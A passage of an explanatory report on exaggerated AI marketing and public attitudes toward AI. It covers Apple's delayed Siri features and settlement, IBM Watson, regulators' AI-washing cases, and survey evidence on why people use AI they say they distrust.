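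The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed a page on Apple's website with the words "Available Now" at the top and descriptions of features below (*Apple Intelligence*, 2025). Apple had released the image tools and the link to ChatGPT only on 11 December 2024, and notifications sorted by priority on 31 March 2025. It had still not released the new Siri. Apple pointed to a footnote saying that some features would come in later updates, but the Division found the footnote too inconspicuous and said that it contradicted the main claim.

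The reviewers did not rule on the Siri commercial, because Apple had agreed to withdraw it permanently. They also accepted Apple's revised web page, which had a notice in bold under each Siri feature that it was still in development. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but said it would follow the recommendations.

Customers had begun to sue by then. Peter Landsheft, a buyer, filed the first case on 19 March 2025, and the court later combined it with others. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, Danitz and King, 2026), written by the customers' lawyers, sets out the arguments on both sides. The customers said they would have paid less for the phones, or not bought them, had they known. They cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which the upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that most interested prospective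 buyers. Apple replied that it had delivered more than 20 other features, that it had said from the outset they would arrive over time, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July but did not decide whether the customers were right (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, and the final hearing is due on 24 February 2027 (Lake, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, 2026). No one will be paid before that hearing.

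The customers' experts used consumer surveys to estimate that buyers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone. Across all roughly 37 million phones, that comes to about $2.3 billion, of which Apple is paying about 11%. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on survey answers about a feature the respondents had never used.

Few buyers seem to be claiming. The lawyers expect claimants to receive at least the full $61.06. If the lawyers obtain the fees and costs they planned to request, about $174 million will be left for customers, enough to pay that on about 2.8 million phones, or 8% of the total. Claimants have to confirm that they expected a new Siri feature and did not get it. Many people ignore such notices whatever they think of the product, so the low number may not mean that most buyers didn't care.

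Apple's sales figures don't settle the matter either. In the last three months of 2024, the first full quarter with the iPhone 16, iPhone revenue was $69.1 billion, about 1% lower than a year earlier. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, said the phones had done better in countries where Apple Intelligence was available. But it was not yet available in China, where Apple also faced strong competition from Huawei. The new Siri was not available anywhere, so comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of promising it.

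The sales figures also show no obvious harm to Apple afterwards. In the last three months of 2025, with the new Siri still unreleased, iPhone revenue rose by 23% to $85.3 billion. Apple had released new models by then, and sales might have risen even more if it had kept its promise. Many iPhone owners would also stay loyal after a disappointment for other reasons, such as their apps and photographs. Users of a new chatbot have much less reason to stay.

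Apple released the features on 14 September 2026, almost two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) lists the abilities Apple had advertised in 2024 as part of a test version called Siri AI. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Apple used Google's Gemini models to train it, and reporters who tried it early found that it could answer complex questions. iPhone owners in the European Union did not get it with that release. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between large technology platforms.

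In a separate lawsuit, shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service argue that the delays cost them billions, according to AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over delayed Siri features reaches massive $250M settlement* (2026). Apple asked the court in February 2026 to dismiss the case, saying the shareholders had no support for blaming temporary falls in its share price on fraud.

### IBM Watson in health care

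IBM's Watson shows how a real achievement can create false expectations. In February 2011 the system beat two champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM was soon promoting it as a tool to help doctors treat cancer. A quiz question has one agreed answer, but choosing a treatment means weighing incomplete records, other illnesses and what the patient wants, and the right choice may be unknown even years later.

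The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on an IBM Watson project that was never regularly used with patients. University auditors criticised how the centre had managed and paid for the project, but did not assess whether the technology worked. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

Watson did better in some tests. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, its recommendations for breast cancer matched a panel of doctors' recommendations in 93% of 638 cases. That is reassuring about safety, but a hospital gains little from software that only matches its specialists' judgment. In January 2022, after spending about $4 billion on health data companies, IBM agreed to sell much of the business, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

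Customers could see that functions Apple had advertised were missing. Hospitals needed years and large budgets to discover what Watson could not do, so advertising that did not exaggerate would have helped them more than most phone buyers.

### False claims about using AI

Neither Apple nor IBM lied about having AI. AI washing means misstating how much AI a product or company uses, most often by exaggerating it. A company can also understate its use of AI, for example because it fears customers will object.

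In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared false claims to use AI with false denials of using it, in an experiment with 401 American adults. Participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it did not, then falling ill a few months later. The insurer paid most of the costs but less than they had expected, and they learned whether it had really used AI to calculate their cover. Participants then rated their attitude to the company, how likely they were to renew, and how betrayed they felt, on scales from 1 to 7.

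| What the insurer said and did | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

Participants judged the false claim to use AI no worse than the true one, but judged the false denial much worse than the true denial (d = 0.97 for attitude). The researchers conclude that hiding AI damages a company more than boasting about it, and suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate.

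The conclusion depends on which groups one compares. An insurer that doesn't use AI can only admit that (3.39) or falsely claim to use it (2.44), and the false claim lowers its score by 0.95 points. An insurer that does use AI can admit it (2.49) or deny it (2.12), and the denial lowers its score by 0.37 points. On this comparison, falsely claiming to use AI does more harm than falsely denying it. The researchers did not report tests of these two differences, but the first is large for groups of about 100 people.

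Both groups who were told that their insurer used AI rated the insurer far below the honest one without AI, whether or not the claim was true. The setting probably explains much of this. Everyone had just received a disappointing payment, and AI in an insurance office offers the customer no obvious benefit. Ratings near 2.5 also leave little room to fall, which could hide some of the harm from a false claim. Someone who paid extra for an AI feature and found that it did not exist might react quite differently, but the experiment did not test this.

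### Where the law draws the line

Under US law, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to deceive them. This rule does not cover puffery, such as "The future of work is here," because reasonable people do not take vague praise as a statement of fact. A company that says its product "cuts the time you spend on email by half" must be able to support that claim.

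The National Advertising Division explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government agency responsible for consumer protection, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it. A company that publishes a claim without one breaks the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, how hard the claim is to test, and what experts in the field would require.

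Context can turn praise into a factual claim. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a factual claim about ingredients when the chain used it beside misleading comparisons with a rival's sauce and dough. Similarly, "A new era for iPhone" would be more like a factual claim beside a film that showed Siri answering a question the real product could not yet handle.

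Predictions are harder to police. A forecast is not deceptive merely because it fails, though it may be if the speaker does not believe it or has no basis for it. Companies that make forecasts to investors also have some legal protection if they add meaningful warnings. The law therefore protects people least against the largest claims. Apple had to answer for "Available Now", but no court could easily decide whether AI is transforming civilisation, so the second claim is probably legally safer for a company to make.

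### Enforcement

The FTC's best-known case about false AI claims was against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop making such claims without evidence. The order dates from January 2025 and lasts 20 years unless the FTC ends it early.

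Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI and claimed that it was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, about as good as tossing a coin. The developers had trained it mainly to recognise academic writing. The FTC's order became final in August 2025 and is due to last 20 years. It required Workado to notify customers and keep evidence for any future claim about accuracy, but included no fine.

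Delphia, an investment firm, said it used AI to analyse its clients' data and predict which companies would succeed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the firm had no such system. Delphia had admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. In March 2024, it paid a $225,000 penalty to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

Political priorities can affect how long such orders last. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, after the White House told it to review decisions that might burden AI innovation. The order concerned a tool that could write fake customer reviews, not a company exaggerating what its AI could do, so the cancellation does not show that the agency has stopped caring about false claims.

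South Korea has taken a lighter approach. In 2025 its Fair Trade Commission and consumer agency searched online shops and found 20 suspected cases of AI washing, mostly household appliances whose "AI" was a simple sensor. The sellers corrected or removed the descriptions without a court case. This probably helped shoppers sooner than a lawsuit would have, but it did little to discourage sellers from trying again.

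Apple's settlement, which came from a private lawsuit, is more than a thousand times as large as DoNotPay's payment. More such lawsuits may follow. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that consumer class actions of this kind are still rare, but that the growing number of regulatory cases has no doubt drawn the attention of lawyers who bring them.

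### One company or all of AI

A customer who felt cheated over Siri might stop trusting Apple, voice assistants, or everything called AI. Research on other products suggests all three are possible. The marketing researchers Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found in 2006 that a scandal at one brand is more likely to harm its competitors when people see the brand as typical of its category and the competitors as similar to it.

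When one AI system fails, people may be especially likely to lose trust in others. In experiments published in 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told people about a mistake in deciding welfare benefits in one American state. Some were told that an algorithm had made the mistake, and others that an official had. The first group was more likely to expect errors from a different algorithm in another state than the second group was to expect errors from a different official. People seem to think algorithms are more alike than people are. But the experiments were about errors rather than exaggerated claims, which give customers a reason to blame a company's executives as well as its software.

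People's behaviour since these failures suggests that the damage to AI in general is limited. By the time IBM sold its health business, the US regulator had authorised several hundred medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Use of chatbots grew rapidly while iPhone owners waited for Siri, and some of those owners may have turned to ChatGPT because Siri disappointed them. But total use could have grown even if some people gave up on AI, and nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the disappointments.

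Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla don't show whether one company's exaggerated claims make people less willing to try another company's AI product, because they measured general attitudes to AI only as background and asked about the effect on a single invented insurer. Researchers could test this better by giving people a working AI product after either an accurate or an exaggerated description, then offering them a different company's product a few weeks later and recording who tries it. No published study appears to have done this.

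How much companies exaggerate depends partly on whom disappointed users blame. In the invented example, the grand campaign with 30% retention kept 50 more users than the modest one, but 450 more people left. If those people blame only the company, its exaggeration will eventually hurt its own business. If they blame AI in general, it will also hurt competitors, including any that described their products honestly.

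## Why people use AI that they say they distrust

More people are using AI despite broken promises like Apple's and despite worry about the technology. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot in February 2026, and about a quarter used one every day. In June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

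Both sets of figures come from Pew Research Center surveys of a panel that represents American adults. Pew questioned 5,119 people in February and 3,488 in June.

### Use and concern in the United States

| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI | The same, ages 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | – | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 39% |
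| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 55% |

Concern about AI jumped between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT was released, and the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since then, while the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled.

In 2021, Pew's question about concern described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, but Pew later dropped the description (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The jump in concern came after that change, so the wording can't explain it. In 2026, Pew began asking about several chatbots together instead of ChatGPT alone, so the latest rise in use is less certain than the earlier ones.

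Average concern has been steady since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so familiarity has evidently not reassured the young. Jobs may be part of the reason. In 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. A student can worry about finding work precisely because a chatbot is so useful for coursework.

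Concern about AI is different from distrust of it. Two other questions in Pew's February survey come closer to measuring distrust. About six in ten adults lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

In a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew had found 63% choosing "too quickly" in February, but 16% of its respondents said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for almost all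 of its respondents. The similar totals are therefore poor evidence that opinion stayed the same between the two surveys.

Americans' answers to a question about harm have changed much more than their answers to Pew's question about concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summed up its results by saying that AI use was rising while views of it were souring. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four, so much of the change may have come from people making up their minds.

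Even heavy users of AI are more often negative than positive about it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March 2026, 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer about AI and 23% a positive one. Among non-users, 46% were negative and 11% positive.

### Trust and use in 47 countries

Between November 2024 and January 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest international survey on the subject, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries directly about their trust in AI. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped fund the study, but University of Melbourne researchers conducted it independently.

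| | All 47 countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally use AI regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 72% | 65% | 84% |

These figures imply that at least 20% of the population, or about three in ten regular users, use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. This minimum assumes that everyone who trusts AI also uses it regularly. The true share is probably higher, because some people who trust AI don't use it. The minimum is similar in advanced economies (19% of the population) and emerging ones (23%).

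Trust still seems to matter, since countries with more trust in AI also have more users. The 54% who were not willing to trust AI include people who were merely unsure. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it as use increased, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

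Using AI while distrusting it seems puzzling partly because we are comparing a general opinion with a particular act. Someone who would not trust "AI systems" may have no doubts about asking one for a recipe. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society. The researchers think this helps explain why people use AI despite their doubts.

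People can also limit their risk by using AI for tasks where a mistake would do little harm, since these don't require much trust. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 20% used them for medical advice and 4% for companionship. Labow reports that before the American elections of November 2026, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue, and 10% to decide how to vote.

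But about two in three employees in the international survey said they had relied on AI's output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some people evidently say they are wary of AI but act as if they trust it, though the survey summary does not show how many of the employees who left output unchecked were also wary.

### The trust paradox

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and her colleagues named this pattern in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (2023), which proposed that people's willingness to use AI can exceed their trust in it. They showed Americans descriptions of AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation, and randomly varied the details. Support for using the technology tended to exceed trust in it, and the gap was especially clear for police surveillance.

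In a second experiment, the researchers looked for beliefs that might explain the gap. They found evidence for four: that AI makes work more efficient, that its benefits outweigh its risks, that future versions will deserve more trust, and that people who don't use it will miss out. The first two concern how effective people think AI is. The third resembles companies' promises of rapid improvement, and some of their advertisements appeal to the fourth, the fear of missing out.

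These results come from mediation analysis, so they are only suggestive. The study also mostly concerned acceptance rather than use. Few people will ever operate a police surveillance system, and someone who supports one may hold two compatible beliefs, that it catches criminals and that the police might abuse it.

Later surveys confirm the gap but do less to explain it. Acceptance exceeded trust by 26 points in the 47 countries. Half of employees there felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, which fits the idea that fear of missing out drives use. However, people can feel this fear and use AI for other reasons, and the experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues on an imagined consulting firm found little sign of it.

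### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The Swiss study by Baumann and colleagues shows how hard it is to find the cause of a change in opinion. A polling company questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. It set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers by factors including education and political orientation to represent the adult population.

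Both groups rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. They also chose how much control people should have over each decision.

| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
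|---|---|---|
| AI "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human should decide with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI should decide, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Opposition grew stronger, but respondents still favoured some combination of people and AI in about two-thirds of their 2023 answers. Acceptance among people with university degrees stayed fairly stable, while those with less education became more critical. Women became significantly less accepting of AI in five of the seven decisions, while men did so in only one, granting loans.

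By the second survey, about 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT, including 15% who used it regularly, so these results do not show that Swiss people were avoiding AI products. A person can sincerely object to software that decides who leaves prison and still use a chatbot to write a letter.

Baumann and colleagues searched 187 Swiss news outlets and found that AI's share of all news tripled during the boom. They think stories about chatbots' errors and biases probably contributed to the scepticism. However, they did not record what each respondent had read, and they state that their study does not identify causes.

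A before-and-after comparison measures only the total change, which may have several causes. The share of people who found AI completely unacceptable rose by about 6 points. Exaggerated promises may have annoyed people enough to produce the whole increase. Or the promises may have made AI more attractive and lowered the share by 2 points, while news of harms raised it by 5 and disappointing experience with chatbots raised it by 3. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Events unrelated to AI could also matter. For example, the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in March 2023 may have made people warier of powerful institutions in general.

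Researchers could separate these causes better if some people had not been exposed to the excitement, but 96% of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues suggest that differences in news coverage may partly explain why acceptance of medical AI fell among French speakers. That explanation is worth testing, but the language regions also differ in many other ways.

### Usefulness and price

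The simplest explanation for rising use is that AI is useful. If so, people who try it should tend to keep using it, especially for tasks where it saves effort. In an experiment published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40% faster and produced better work. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the others to say they used ChatGPT in their real jobs, and after two months they were still 1.6 times as likely.

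People also report being more productive with chatbots. In a Pew survey, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users thought they benefited. Far fewer reported any effect on their happiness or relationships. These answers may partly reflect the placebo effect, but that can't explain why Noy and Zhang's participants worked faster.

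Usefulness can also explain why use grew while concern stayed high. The models improved quickly, which gave people more reasons both to use them and to worry about jobs. The synthesis by Li and colleagues left out routine use, so it can't be used to estimate how much usefulness contributes to lasting use.

Free access makes it easier for people to try AI they doubt. If this helps explain why they use it, many people should be using free versions, and some would stop if they had to pay. In the 47-country survey, most employees who used AI at work chose free public tools like ChatGPT over those their employer provided. This suggests that price and convenience matter, though many of these employees might have been willing to pay. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, so free access alone can't explain why use kept rising, but free access combined with better models might.

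### AI that arrives by default

Companies also build AI into software that people already have. iPhone owners, for instance, get Apple's AI features even if they bought the phone for other reasons. If this explained most of the increase in AI use, the most widely used AI would be whatever came with popular software, and many people would use AI without having decided to.

In Pew's survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than said they used chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure. Defaults can have lasting effects. When Hunt Allcott and other economists changed some people's default search engine from Google to Bing in an experiment, many never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention to it.

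This explanation works less well for chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta have put their assistants into widely used products, yet in February 2026 only 24% of American adults used Gemini, 17% used Copilot and 14% used Meta AI. ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out, was used by 44%. Gillespie and colleagues asked about intentional use, so defaults that people barely notice should account for little of their 66%.

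### Employers and colleagues

Employers can make workers use AI whatever the workers think of it, as in the imagined case of Ruth, the claims handler. The best evidence on employers' influence comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect. About 83% had used chatbots for work where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% where the employer did not. But employers did not give encouragement at random. Those whose staff had most to gain from chatbots were probably keener to promote them, so encouragement may not explain the whole difference. The figures are also for encouragement, which is milder than a requirement to use AI.

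AI use seems to have risen no faster at work than at home, which suggests that employers were not responsible for most of the growth. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI for their jobs fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it for personal activities fell from 51% to 38%, a drop of 13 points in each case. Some people may have learned to use AI at work and then started using it at home, so employers could have contributed to both increases.

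Many employees also use AI in ways their employers have not asked for. Almost half of those in the 47-country survey admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and more than half had avoided revealing that they used it. They would have little reason to hide it if their employers required it.

Colleagues and friends could spread AI by showing what it can do or by making it seem normal. If so, use should cluster in offices and among friends, but it could also cluster there because people in one office tend to do similar work and friends tend to have similar interests. The experiments on workplace norms and on firms that learned about their competitors' investments give some reason to think that other people's choices matter. But they measured regret and plans, so they can't show how many people have started using AI because of their peers.

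### Optimism about science

People's general outlook may also affect how they respond to AI, whatever companies tell them about it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, starting in 2024 or 2025. Of the 33,803 who said AI was either good or bad for humanity, 57% said it was good.

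The researchers trained a statistical model to predict these answers from 287 other pieces of information about each person. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. It was often among the ten most important predictors in 20 of the 24 samples, far more than for any other answer.

The model as a whole was only moderately accurate, which leaves much of the difference in people's opinions unexplained. Given one person who thought AI was good and another who thought it was bad, it correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, it was right about 75% of the time. Optimism about science could still be important despite this small difference, since other answers may carry some of the same information.

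The link also varied between countries. It was strongest in a group of ten mostly secular places, including Sweden, Japan and the United States. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco there was no clear link, although people there who had an opinion were the most favourable to AI, at 66% on average.

Optimism about science probably does more to explain who likes AI than why its use has grown. Such a general attitude is unlikely to have changed fast enough to more than double ChatGPT use in three years. Flanders and Nungsari also measured a judgment about humanity, not whether anyone used AI. Still, if opinions of AI rest partly on beliefs people held before they saw any advertisement for it, a campaign may have a limited effect on those opinions. Decades of promotion by technology companies could have helped form those earlier beliefs, but the survey can't test that.

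### How much could be due to marketing

If marketing has increased use, it has more likely done so by making people aware of AI products and curious enough to try them than by making them like or trust AI. Opinions did not improve in the American surveys as use grew, and trust fell in the 17 countries that researchers surveyed twice, although opinions might have become even worse without marketing. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, many people who had tried a useful product continued to use it, so an advertisement that leads someone to try a product could also lead to continued use.

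The timing of ChatGPT's growth gives little sign that paid advertising was essential. OpenAI ran its first Super Bowl commercial in February 2025. In Pew's surveys, use of ChatGPT rose by 11 percentage points in roughly the year before that and by 10 in the year after. This comparison is crude, because Pew changed its question and because growth might have slowed without the advertising. It also doesn't account for free publicity, which ChatGPT had plenty of from the start.

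Marketing may also have caused some of the concern. Predictions that AI will transform all work can alarm people as well as attract them. In the experiment by Merritt and colleagues, the video about displaced workers alarmed managers. American concern rose in 2023, during the first big wave of publicity, which fits this idea. But average concern has not risen further since then, even though companies have continued to promote AI heavily.

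On this evidence, marketing in the broad sense, including keynotes and the news stories they generate, could account for anything from a small part of the growth in use to most of it. Better surveys alone would not produce a firm figure, because the effect of each cause depends on the others. Suppose that, of 100 people, 10 would use a helpful but unpublicised chatbot, 5 would use a useless but famous one, and 40 would use one that was both helpful and famous. Without publicity, 30 of those 40 would not use it, so publicity seems to account for three-quarters of them. But publicity without a helpful product would attract only 5. Neither figure is publicity's true share, since most of the 40 needed both.

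A company could measure the effect of its own advertising by withholding advertisements from randomly chosen cities and, six months later, comparing how many people use its product there and in other cities. This experiment would not measure the effect of a keynote or a newspaper headline, which reaches every city on the same day.
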